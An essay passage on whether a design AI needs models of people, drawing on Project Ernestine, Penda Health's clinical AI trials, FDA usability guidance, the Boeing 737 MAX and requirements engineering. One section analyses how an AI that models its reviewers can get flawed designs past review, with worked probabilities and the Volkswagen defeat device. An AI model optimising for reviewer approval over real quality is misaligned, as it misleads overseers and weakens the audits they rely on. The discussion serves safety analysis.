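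Suppose a clerk must enter a four-digit quantity on an order form. In one design, the clerk reaches for the mouse, clicks the quantity box, returns to the keyboard to type the digits, then reaches for the mouse again and clicks "Save". In another, the clerk presses Tab to reach the box, types the digits and presses Enter. The standard times below come from DePaul University's *Constants and Rules for performing a GOMS Keystroke Analysis*, and the sum excludes any wait for the computer to respond.

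| Action | Standard time | Mouse design | Keyboard design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapping a key or mouse button | 0.2 s | 6 taps, 1.2 s | 6 taps, 1.2 s |
| Pointing with the mouse | 1.1 s | 2 times, 2.2 s | None |
| Moving the hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 s | 3 times, 1.2 s | None |
| Preparing mentally for the next step | 1.35 s | 2 times, 2.7 s | 2 times, 2.7 s |
| Total | | 7.3 s | 3.9 s |

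The keyboard design saves 3.4 seconds per order, so a clerk who enters 500 orders a day would save about 28 minutes.

This model of the clerk consists of four numbers and some rules about when an expert pauses to think. It describes the clerk only at the level of task performance and includes nothing about what the clerk believes or wants. It also cannot predict how long a beginner will take to discover the Tab key, how often the clerk will type the wrong digits, or whether the clerk will dislike working without a mouse.

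The keystroke-level model is the simplest of the GOMS models, according to *A Guide to GOMS Model Usability*. GOMS stands for goals, operators (small actions such as a keypress or a glance), methods (practised sequences of operators) and selection rules (for choosing between methods). The most complex version, CPM-GOMS, models people doing several things at once. A telephone operator listens, reads and types at the same time, so adding up the times for all the actions overestimates the length of a call. *Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993) gives a sample call for which simple addition produced 17.85 seconds, when the call took 13.

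CPM-GOMS also records which actions have to wait for which others. For each action,

finish time = its own duration + the latest finish time among the actions it waits for

and the call ends when the last action finishes. The chain of actions that determines the total is called the critical path. Suppose a customer takes five seconds to read out a card number, and the operator has two seconds of typing to do in the meantime. A designer who removes a keystroke shortens the typing but not the call, because the operator still has to wait for the customer.

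The part of such a model that describes people is again small. Gray and colleagues used average times from earlier research for actions that a camera can't record, including 0.05 seconds for a simple mental step and 0.29 seconds for reading a short word or code.

### The slower workstation

Gray and colleagues applied the method when New England Telephone was deciding whether to buy new workstations for the operators who answered when a caller dialled 0. These operators set up collect calls, person-to-person calls and calls charged to a card. The company's parent, NYNEX, handled so many calls that cutting one second from the average call would save an estimated $3 million a year.

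The proposed workstation looked better than the old one in almost every respect. It had a sharper screen with windows and icons, received data four times as fast and filled the screen sooner. Its designers had moved the most-used keys closer together and removed keystrokes from most types of call. A simple calculation subtracted 0.28 seconds for each removed keystroke and 0.88 seconds for the time saved in filling the screen. It predicted that calls would be 4.1 seconds shorter, a saving of 18.6 per cent, or about $12.2 million a year. NYNEX had paid for a large field trial because of hopes based on a calculation of this kind.

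Gray and colleagues built their models without seeing the trial's results. They videotaped eight experienced operators handling staged calls on the old workstation, chose one call for each of 15 common types, and worked out which actions had to finish before others could start. They then rebuilt each call for the new workstation from the manufacturer's documents, without watching anyone use it. With each call weighted by how common its type was, the models predicted that the new workstation would be 0.63 seconds slower.

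In the four-month field trial, 24 operators handled real calls on the new workstation while 24 matched colleagues did so on the old one. The new group improved during the first month and then levelled off, after which its calls took 0.65 seconds longer than the other group's. Buying the new workstations would have added almost $2 million a year to NYNEX's operating costs.

The models also showed why calls took longer on the new workstation. Operators chose a greeting after reading the first line on the screen. The new workstation completed the screen sooner, but by the manufacturer's estimate it showed that first line 0.57 seconds later, which delayed every call. Many of the keystrokes it eliminated had been made while the operator was waiting for the customer anyway, so removing them saved no time. In one type of call, the new procedure removed two keystrokes from the beginning and added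 one at the end, where the operator had nothing else to wait for, so the call took longer despite needing fewer keystrokes. The designers had also moved the key that ends a call from the far left of the keyboard to the right, so operators could no longer reach for it with the left hand while the right was still typing.

The simple calculation also used a fact about people, the time an average typist takes to press a key, but it went wrong because it ignored the order of the work. To correct it, an analyst needed to know that operators read the first line before they speak and type while customers are talking. A designer can record these facts about the job on a chart without any theory of what operators think.

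The agreement between 0.63 and 0.65 makes the models look more precise than they were. For eight of the 15 types of call, the models missed the actual length by more than 20 per cent, and these errors partly cancelled in the average. The models were better at comparing the workstations, and correctly predicted the direction of the difference for 12 of the 15 types.

The analysis did not require a model of choice or acceptance. The company would buy the workstations and assign operators to them, so adoption did not depend on whether each operator liked the screen. A science-only AI with the standard times, the manufacturer's documents and a chart of each call could have made the same prediction and then suggested displaying the first line sooner. It would have needed to know how long each phrase in the conversations lasted and what had to wait for it, but not the words themselves. However,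 somebody would still have had to videotape the operators and draw the charts.

### Work that nobody has written down

In many jobs, the written procedure differs from what people do, and a designer who relies on the procedure can make an accurate product that people struggle to use. Google's eye-screening system in Thailand was an early example. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes how nurses in 11 clinics used the system to check photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The system had done well in laboratory tests, but it rejected about a fifth of the clinics' photographs as too poor to read, partly because many nurses worked in rooms they could not darken.

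Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, provides more detailed evidence. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's tool AI Consult, in which a large language model reads a clinician's notes during a visit and points out possible mistakes.

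In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians pressed a button when they wanted feedback. Penda's quality team checked 100 random cases, found no unsafe advice, and scored 85 of the responses four or five out of five. Yet clinicians used the tool in only about 60 per cent of visits, and they often ignored advice that was correct and easy to act on. They might have responded the same way to an AI that knew everything about disease but nothing about clinics, because the medical advice was not the problem.

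The second version, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, ran in the background and returned a colour. Green meant the model had found no problems, and yellow offered advice that the clinician could choose to open. Red produced a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge, but the clinician still made the decision. Penda's staff made hundreds of design decisions, many about details of the working day that a medical textbook would not cover.

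| What Penda found | What it changed |
|---|---|
| When the tool checked notes only as a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, the clinician had often explained the plan already and found it awkward to take back | The tool checks each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moves on from it |
| Clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming | A green tick shows that the model has no concerns |
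| Red alerts about gaps in a patient's history came too often for the way the clinics took notes | The threshold for a red alert is more lenient |
| The tool asked for tests that the clinics could not do | The model's instructions reflect what is available |
| With many clinicians using the tool at once, replies came too slowly | Engineers rewrote the code to bring the average reply below three seconds |
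| Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines | Coaches taught them to write notes during the visit |

Testing before the launch had not revealed the slow replies. Penda discovered them by shadowing clinicians at every clinic. When choosing a model, Penda preferred quick replies to the more careful reasoning of slower models, because advice that arrived after the decision was of little use.

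Even the redesigned tool had little effect on behaviour at first. The quality team counted the visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. For comparison, the tool also ran silently for clinicians who could not see its alerts. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer problems unresolved than those who did not. Penda then chose respected clinicians at each clinic to coach their colleagues, discussed real cases in training sessions and told clinicians how their rates compared with everyone else's. The rate of unresolved alerts fell substantially.

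To measure the tool's effect on care, Penda had given it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 32 per cent fewer errors in taking histories, 10 per cent fewer in ordering tests, 16 per cent fewer in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

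It is hard to separate the effects of the software and the coaching, because only clinicians with the tool received coaching about their alerts. The physicians judged care from written records, so better notes may account for some of what looked like better care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of an almost identical tool in 16 Penda clinics. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers saw the 9,691 enrolled patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range was from 45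 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The tool did improve the records. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. It may also have helped individual patients. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer named Njeri credited the tool with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant, which a specialist later confirmed.

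An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the most serious warnings in the trial, and rated about 92 per cent of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of these cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4 per cent of cases.

Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had pushed hard for its use in the earlier study. This difference does not prove that coaching produced the earlier benefit, because the two studies measured different outcomes. Treatment failures were also rare, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and Penda's relatively high standards may have left less room for improvement. The figures on red alerts support the narrower conclusion that good advice often changed only part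 of what a clinician did, even after a careful redesign.

### When a model of the task is enough

Routine is one reason the telephone models worked so well. Operators recognised each kind of call and used a practised method, and the workstation prevented many kinds of error. A clinical officer, by contrast, may see patients of any age with almost any complaint on the same day, so no set of 15 typical visits could represent the job. But parts of clinical work are routine too, and written rules worked well for those parts, though poorly for the more varied work. In 2019 and 2020, Penda introduced simple decision trees that reminded clinicians what the guidelines recommended for some common conditions. Within a year, and with the help of other quality-improvement efforts, adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

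It also matters whether an observer can record what people do. A videotape captured nearly everything relevant about a telephone call. Penda's electronic records also captured a great deal, but they didn't show when a clinician had already promised a patient a particular treatment. Even routine work can differ from its documentation. The tapes in Project Ernestine showed operators making extra keystrokes, some left over from obsolete procedures. An AI that had read only the current manual would not have known about these keystrokes.

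Many of Penda's discoveries became simple requirements. "Reply within three seconds" is as easy to test as a voltage. But such requirements are hard to find and pass on, which is why innovation researchers call this kind of knowledge sticky information.

A requirement is harder to write when people change their behaviour in response to the product. The telephone operators took about a month to get used to the new workstation, and then their performance stayed roughly stable. Clinicians who see too many alerts start to ignore them, so the effect of an alert depends on how many others the tool produces. Roughly,

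errors corrected = number of alerts × share that are correct × share that clinicians act on

Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict threshold produces 10 correct alerts a day and clinicians act on 80 per cent of them, which corrects 8 errors. A looser threshold produces 30 correct alerts a day, but clinicians act on only 20 per cent of them, which corrects 6. A designer who assumed clinicians would still act on 80 per cent would expect it to correct 24.

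To choose the threshold in advance, a designer would have to predict how clinicians will respond to interruptions. That prediction is at the level of choice and acceptance, where the worry about manipulation applies to some extent.

Penda's staff, not the language model, adjusted the thresholds after testing them with clinicians, and colleagues did the persuading. A science-only AI could similarly deliver a design with an adjustable threshold and let people at the clinic set it. The AI would then need no model of how clinicians respond, but finding the right setting would take repeated trials with real users, unless simulated users could replace some of them. Penda took 11 months to get from the first version to the second, and was still adjusting the second during the first month of the study.

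## Does designing for a regulator mean predicting the regulator?

Many products need official permission before anyone can use them, however well they fit existing work. A designer who has to satisfy a regulator may be aiming at any of three targets:

- **Meeting a published rule.** Jet fuel must stay liquid down to −40°C, for example.
- **Producing the evidence that officials ask for.** This might be a trial in which nurses set up a drug pump without making dangerous mistakes.
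- **Maximising the chance that officials say yes.** A designer could do this by making the pump safer, but also by giving a risky component a reassuring name.

Only a designer who wants to maximise the chance of approval needs to model a particular judge, which is the fourth level of human model. A laboratory can check a fuel's freezing point with a thermometer. The trial requires facts about nurses, but not about the officials who will read the results.

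In practice the targets overlap, because some published rules can't be checked with an instrument. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, quotes an American regulation that requires makers of large aircraft to design their warning systems to "minimize crew errors". The maker has to submit analysis and tests as evidence that it has done so, and officials then decide whether the evidence is good enough.

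### Evidence about users

A designer of medical devices may need to know a lot about people without knowing anything about the regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) explains how a manufacturer can show the agency that people can use a device safely. The advice, which is not legally binding, covers everything the user sees, hears or touches, including the packaging and the instructions.

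FDA defines a "use error" as a user's action, or failure to act, that the manufacturer did not expect and that leads to a result the user did not expect. The result must be harmful or potentially harmful, and a device fault can't be its only cause. A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or skips it.

The manufacturer first describes the intended users, including their strength, eyesight, memory, reading ability and experience with similar devices. Nearly all of these traits belong to either the body-and-senses level or the task-performance level. FDA also lists users' willingness to learn a new device, which is closer to choice and acceptance.

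The manufacturer then tests the final design on at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Groups count as distinct if they do different tasks with the device or differ in ways that affect how they use it. Nurses and patients at home would be separate groups, so a pump for both would need at least 30 participants. The manufacturer's own employees normally should not take part. Participants receive the same training as real users and then wait at least an hour, and sometimes days, because people forget what they have learned. They perform every critical task without help and without describing their thoughts aloud. Observers record errors and near misses, since people do not always notice their own mistakes, and interview the participants afterwards.

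The figure of 15 comes largely from a 2003 study by Faulkner. She had 60 people use one computer program and measured how many of its known problems smaller samples of them would have revealed. Samples of five revealed 86 per cent of the problems on average, but one revealed only 55 per cent. Samples of 15 revealed 97 per cent on average and never less than 90 per cent. Doubling the sample to 30 added less than two percentage points to the average.

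FDA warns that no formula gives the correct sample size, because users differ in how likely they are to run into a given problem. A simple formula still shows what a small test can miss. If each participant independently has a chance p of running into a problem, then

chance that at least one of n participants runs into it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A test with 15 participants has a 79 per cent chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in ten, but only 26 per cent for one that affects one user in 50. A test without errors is therefore good evidence that common mistakes are absent, but weak evidence that rare ones are.

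A science-only AI could not work out the results of such a test from physics, but it would not have to run the test itself. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush a tube before disconnecting it from the patient because the options on the screen confuse them. The manufacturer changes the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the mistake again. Staff could give the AI this finding in a sentence, which would teach it something about how people read a screen but nothing about how an FDA official reads a report.

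FDA sets no numerical pass mark, so officials have to judge at the end whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In another example, several people skip disinfecting a finger before a blood test although they know the risk. One explanation is "that's just not how I do it". FDA would accept the remaining risk, because another redesign would probably not help and the device's benefits outweigh the risk. A manufacturer that could predict how much risk officials will tolerate would have an advantage. But it can also ask them some questions directly, and FDA encourages manufacturers to submit a draft test plan before running the test.

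The FDA revised the guidance on 3 August 2026. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the agency's list of changes consists of updated definitions, a shorter section on documentation and the removal of a model report. None of these concerns the number of participants. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) also concludes that the core expectations have not changed, including testing with every distinct group of users.

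Separate guidance, in force since 1 August 2026, covers how much of this evidence manufacturers should send to the FDA. Agency staff went through some examples at a public briefing, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026).

| Product | What the manufacturer should submit about its use |
|---|---|
| Software that detects lesions better than before, with the same screen and controls | A short statement that the change does not affect use |
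| An implanted drug pump with a larger reservoir | An explanation of why the change affects no critical task |
| A new single-use lancet for drawing blood, similar to those already on sale | An explanation of why such a simple, familiar design needs no new test data |
| The same drug pump, programmed with a colour touchscreen instead of a monochrome screen | A full report, including a new test with users |

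The table resembles the argument about drop-in replacements. If a new version changes nothing the user deals with, the manufacturer has to submit almost nothing new about people. However, the categories apply only to what the manufacturer submits. It still has to consider users while developing the device, and should keep its records.

Manufacturers still face some uncertainty about the regulator. At the briefing, FDA staff said that manufacturers have the most discretion when deciding whether to submit a new test for a product that involves critical tasks. That decision depends partly on how complex the product is to use, and the staff said that complexity depends too much on context to have a fixed definition. When the decision is unclear, a manufacturer has to estimate what reviewers will want or ask them.

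### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing meant the 737 MAX to be easy to adopt. It would succeed an aircraft that airlines already flew, pilots of the older model would need no new simulator training, and the FAA would certify it as a change to an existing type. The FAA granted the amended type certificate in March 2017, half a century after certifying the first 737. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, lists "Level B" training, which does not involve a flight simulator, as a design objective. The staff wrote the report after two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people, and found that Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with a new Airbus model.

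The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor. Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up further when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Part of the solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail.

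According to the NTSB, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and a sensor showed an angle of attack above a certain threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly for no reason.

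Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not, and rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating implied that the event would be rare and might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. It depended on Boeing's assumption, following FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it at once without exceptional skill or strength, and follow a procedure from memory. According to the House committee, federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. In a flight simulator, however, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose the problem and respond, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in a document dated March 2016, a year before certification.

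The NTSB found another weakness in the simulator tests behind the rating. Boeing had moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating a fault that could cause MCAS to move it. On real flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake, which normally warns that the wing is about to lose lift, and set off airspeed and altitude alerts.

Three crews faced this combination and responded differently. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The next day, a different crew in the same aircraft countered the movement more than 20 times before losing control. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently cut the power but still had to pull hard on the controls to keep the aircraft level. Flight data suggest the power was on again shortly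 before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alerts at once. It also noted that FAA guidance had allowed these assumptions without giving clear direction on multiple alerts. Its seven recommendations to the FAA included developing better methods for checking assumptions about pilots and then requiring manufacturers to use them.

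The mistaken model of pilots therefore came partly from the regulator, and it was a model of how pilots perform tasks. A science-only AI given the four-second figure as a design constraint would probably have made the same mistake. A simulator trial with ordinary airline pilots and the full set of alerts might have corrected it, but knowing more about FAA officials would not have. Such trials produce the kind of evidence the FDA asks for with medical devices.

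Boeing also tried to influence how officials would treat the system. The committee cites an internal email from June 2013 about a plan to describe MCAS as part of the speed trim system, an existing function of the 737, to avoid stricter certification requirements and effects on pilot training. Whoever made the plan needed only a simple model of the regulator, in which a new function would attract more attention than an extension of an old one. The description had some technical basis, since the NTSB calls MCAS an extension of the speed trim system. An official who read it could not have told from the wording alone that Boeing had chosen it for its effect.

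The committee also criticised Boeing for withholding information. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers about the ten-second simulator result, which the committee called "inexcusable" while acknowledging that no rule required disclosure. Some Boeing employees checked the aircraft on the FAA's behalf, and one of them agreed to the plan for describing MCAS. In 2016, one such employee raised concerns internally about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but did not tell the FAA. An audit can thus lose its independence for ordinary institutional reasons, without anyone making sophisticated predictions about the auditor.

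Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee took the crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the regulations needed repair. A science-only AI would probably not have thought of presenting a new function as an old one. But Boeing's managers could have done that themselves, no matter who or what designed the software. They could also have asked the AI for a design that required no new simulator training for pilots. A designer can meet that requirement by making the new aircraft behave like the old one, or by adding software whose failures no pilot has trained for.

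### What a pass is worth

The Boeing case involved people trying to influence other people. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about independent audits concerns an AI that has learned what its reviewers approve of, and the argument applies even if the AI does not intend to mislead them.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that one design in ten is good and that 90 per cent of good designs pass review. If the designer knows nothing about the reviewer, 5 per cent of bad designs also pass. If the designer aims at the reviewer's approval, 60 per cent of them do. The results for 1,000 designs are as follows.

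| | Designer cannot predict the reviewer | Designer aims at the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs that pass | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Bad designs that pass | 45 of 900 | 540 of 900 |
| All designs that pass | 135 | 630 |
| Chance that a design that passes is good | 67% | 14% |

In general, if g is the share of designs that are good, a the share of good designs that pass and b the share of bad designs that pass, then

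chance that a design that passes is good = (g × a) / (g × a + (1 − g) × b)

Before the review, each design has a 10 per cent chance of being good. Passing an independent review raises that to 67 per cent, but passing a review that the designer set out to satisfy raises it only to 14 per cent. A pass loses most of its value in the second case because many more bad designs look good, even though the reviewer is no worse at recognising good ones.

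*Thoughts on Human Models* bases its case for expecting b to rise on two overlapping targets, a good transit system and a transit system that people approve of. An AI that knows about trains and roads but not about reviewers has few ways to win approval except by producing a good design. An AI that also knows about the reviewers can win approval in other ways, and will tend to do so if a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this error rather than the opposite one, designs that are better than they look, because people check the designs and keep the ones that look good.

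They compare this to an exam. If a student has studied only past papers, the mark reflects skill at passing exams rather than knowledge of the subject, and the higher the mark, the less it reveals about that knowledge. In information theory terms, modelling people increases the mutual information between the AI's designs and the reviewer's judgement, meaning that each reveals more about the other. The review then adds less to what the design process already contained.

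Avoiding human models does not fully remove the problem. If developers reject a flawed design, revise the AI and try again, the whole process still favours designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only when people review a design, not throughout the AI's own search.

Knowledge of people might also make the designs better. If 60 per cent of bad designs pass, the formula implies that the share of good designs has to rise from 10 to about 57 per cent before a passing design is as likely to be good as it was with an independent reviewer. Such a large improvement is perhaps not impossible for a product that people handle all day. A designer might also get much of it without helping bad designs to pass. Data on how far passengers can walk or how nurses misread a screen could increase the share of good designs, while information about a particular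 reviewer mainly helps bad designs to pass. This is a reason for developers to supply the data on users and withhold the information about reviewers, as far as they can separate the two.

### Gaming a test without knowing anyone

A critic could reply that b can rise even if the designer has no model of people. For example, the original jet fuel standard set no minimum for aromatics, so a powerful search for the cheapest fuel that met it might have found one that made seals leak, without modeling the regulator.

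Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. The software needed only facts about how a car moves during a test, although the company's engineers had human motives.

Manufacturers can also exploit numerical targets for how well people use a product. Slides from the National Academies give an example: 90 per cent of first-time users should program a drug pump in under five minutes. According to the slides, some manufacturers claimed to have beaten such targets without explaining the risk from the failures they had observed, and the FDA does not accept these targets for product approval.

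This reply is correct but incomplete. The value of b depends on how much the test leaves out and how hard the designer searches for designs that exploit the omissions. Both can be large for a purely physical test, and a science-only AI would presumably search very hard. Keeping it ignorant of people would therefore protect a published test much less than it protects a human review.

Human reviewers are still useful because they can ask about things no published test covers. A reviewer might notice that a pump's battery door opens when a nurse lifts it by the handle. An AI that cannot predict such questions has to design a generally sound pump or risk having it rejected. Regulators can also make physical tests less predictable, for instance by taking cars from dealers at random and measuring their exhaust on ordinary roads. Applicants would still know what the rule requires, but they could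 not prepare for one particular test.

FDA's user tests have some of this unpredictability. A manufacturer knows the tasks and the kinds of people involved, but not what 15 strangers will do with the device. But the manufacturer also plans and runs the test, so it could leave out a situation in which the device performs badly. Boeing's simulator tests left out the accompanying alerts, so the pilots in them faced an easier problem than the crews did later. That risk is one reason for officials to read the plan before the test.

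### Keeping the prediction separate

Companies have legitimate reasons to predict what regulators will do. A drug company may spend many years on a medicine before it applies for approval, and investors want to know how likely approval is. In 2019 Andrew Lo, Kien Wei Siah and Chi Heem Wong published *Machine Learning with Statistical Imputation for Predicting Drug Approvals*, which used data on past drugs and clinical trials to estimate the chance that a drug in development would be approved. Useful predictors included trial results and the developer's track record.

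A model of this kind can't design molecules, and a program that does so doesn't need one. The regulator's decision can therefore be predicted by a separate tool that managers or investors use. But the example is weaker evidence about predicting officials than it may appear. Many drugs never win approval because they fail in trials, so much of what such a model predicts is whether the drug works. It doesn't need to represent what any individual reviewer believes or overlooks.

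How well the separation protects the audit depends on how people use the predictions. If a manager uses one to choose between two finished drugs, the designing program receives no information about the regulator. But if another program generates thousands of candidates and keeps those with the highest predicted chance of approval, predicted approval has become the target. The more the prediction reflects reviewers' habits rather than the drug's quality, the further the value of a pass will fall towards the 14 per cent in the invented example.

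A company can also use the tool to decide what evidence to collect. Suppose the tool predicts that approval is unlikely because nobody has tested the drug on patients over 75. The company could run a trial in that age group. The drug might do badly, which would give the reviewers more reason to reject it than before.

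## Can someone else write the requirements?

Developers could keep knowledge about users away from a science-only AI, just as a drug company can keep its predictions about a regulator away from the program that designs the molecules. A requirement writer, a person or separate system that turns wishes about the world into a specification, would have the facts about users and give the AI only the numbers that follow from them.

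### Drexler's engineering system

Drexler sketched such an arrangement of several specialist programs in the appendix to his 2015 report. To see what each would do, suppose a rural clinic wants a refrigerator that keeps vaccines cold during power cuts.

1. A "chat-and-sketch bot" discusses the request with the clinic's staff in everyday language and drawings. It asks how long the power cuts last and how hot the room gets, then produces annotated diagrams and tables of performance criteria.
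2. A specification generator turns these into a formal description of the task, which Drexler calls "essentially physical". The refrigerator must stay between 2 and 8°C for 72 hours without power in a room at 43°C, and weigh no more than 25 kilograms. The reason for the weight limit, that one nurse has to move it, stays behind with the bot.
3. Design generators propose refrigerators that might meet the description. They can start from a catalogue of earlier solutions.
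4. Design evaluators test and score each proposal. They can send the harder calculations to a simulation server, which specialises in physical modelling.
5. A curator adds designs to the catalogue if they are new and perform well enough. This gives the system a memory for designs but not for conversations.
6. A specification explainer works in the opposite direction. If a requirement is ambiguous, contradictory or impossible to meet, the explainer reports this in a form that the bot can present to the staff.

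The work in the middle of this chain is ordinary physics. Suppose the cabinet has two square metres of wall, with 10 centimetres of foam that conducts 0.02 watts per metre per degree. With 43°C outside and 5°C inside,

heat entering = 0.02 × 2 × 38 / 0.1 ≈ 15 watts

Over 72 hours this comes to about 3.9 megajoules, enough to melt 12 kilograms of ice, so a design that relies on ice has to carry at least that much. If no cabinet can do so while weighing no more than 25 kilograms, the staff hear about the conflict and may decide to accept wheels or a shorter period without power.

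In Drexler's account, the programs that talk to people contribute nothing to the engineering. Developers could therefore restrict what the engineering programs know about people without making those programs worse at engineering. He thought such a system could work at a superintelligent level without substantial risk, but he conceded that one built to this template might still be unacceptably dangerous. Designing a circuit and planning a strategy both involve working out the means to an end, and he saw no sharp line between them. The appendix is a proposal and is not based on any experiment.

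It is also vague about where the facts behind a specification come from. Asking the staff is enough to learn about the power cuts, but not about behaviour that users do not foresee or do not admit. None of the programs in the sketch is meant to discover such behaviour.

### Requirements, specifications and domain knowledge

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that establishes what a system should do, has a more exact account of this step. The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). In Zave's summary, the environment around a machine is not just the most important thing about its requirements but the only thing. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page, lists the paper's definitions, which separate three kinds of statement:

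- **A requirement (R)** describes the world as the customer would like it to be because of the product.
- **Domain knowledge (K)** describes the world as it is with or without the product's help.
- **A specification (S)** describes what the product must do, in terms that somebody can build from directly.

The requirement writer has finished when

S, K ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from the statements on its left. If the product does what S specifies, and the world is as K describes, the customer gets R. For a science-only AI, the most important consequence is that a programmer who has S can build the software and check it without referring to K or R (Jackson 1997, *The meaning of requirements*, which writes E for K).

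Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, worked through a small case, the software for a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo wants entries never to exceed payments. The computer cannot detect a visitor entering, but it can detect a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. Two facts about turnstiles close the gap. Nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push it while it is locked. The writer can therefore specify that the software unlock the barrier only while coins outnumber pushes, which gives

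entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

The programmer needs to know about four electrical signals and nothing about visitors, even though a fact about people shaped the rule. The zoo did not require payments and entries to alternate, because that would inconvenience teachers with groups of children. A teacher can put in 30 coins and then send 30 children through. The programmer is told only to compare total payments with total entries.

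Jackson and Zave also gave rules for recognising a specification. A specification mentions only events that the product shares with its surroundings, constrains only events that the product controls, and depends only on what has already happened. "Visitors must pay" is not a specification because no software can make a person insert a coin.

A stricter specification can sometimes replace an assumption about people. In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) give students the example of a traffic light that never shows green in two crossing directions. This prevents collisions only if drivers obey the light and their cars work. The lecturers then ask how to make that assumption unnecessary, and suggest steel walls that rise out of the road on red. Walls would be expensive, but the design would no longer depend on drivers choosing to stop.

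If K is false, a product can meet its specification and still fail. Boeing, for example, wrongly assumed that pilots would react to MCAS within seconds. Jackson adds that K has to describe the world after the product is in use, and that changes in human habits and skills are notoriously hard to predict. A designer can therefore work without knowing about people only if somebody else describes them correctly.

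### A drug that lasts six months

HIV prevention shows how much can depend on K. Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. For years PrEP was a daily pill, which reduces the risk of infection by more than 90 per cent in people who take it consistently.

*Tenofovir-Based Preexposure Prophylaxis for HIV Infection among African Women* (Marrazzo, Ramjee and colleagues, 2015) reports the main results of the VOICE trial, which tested two kinds of daily pill and a vaginal gel. The trial enrolled 5,029 women in South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe between 2009 and 2012. None of the products reduced infections across the groups that received them. *Understanding women's motivations to participate in MTN-003/VOICE* reports that more than 90 per cent of participants stayed in the trial and that they returned few unused products.

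Blood tests explained the result. *Divergent adherence estimates with pharmacokinetic and behavioural measures in the MTN-003 (VOICE)* (van der Straten, Brown and colleagues, 2016) compared four ways of detecting that a woman was not using her pills, based on one randomly chosen visit for each of 314 women in the groups that received real drugs.

| Method | Sign that a woman was not taking the pills | Share of women |
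|---|---|---|
| Blood test | Drug level consistent with no pills in the past week | 69% |
| Interview | Said she had taken none in the past week | 4% |
| Questionnaire on a computer | Reported taking none in the past week | 6% |
| Count of returned pills | Had used at most 75% of the month's supply | 8% |

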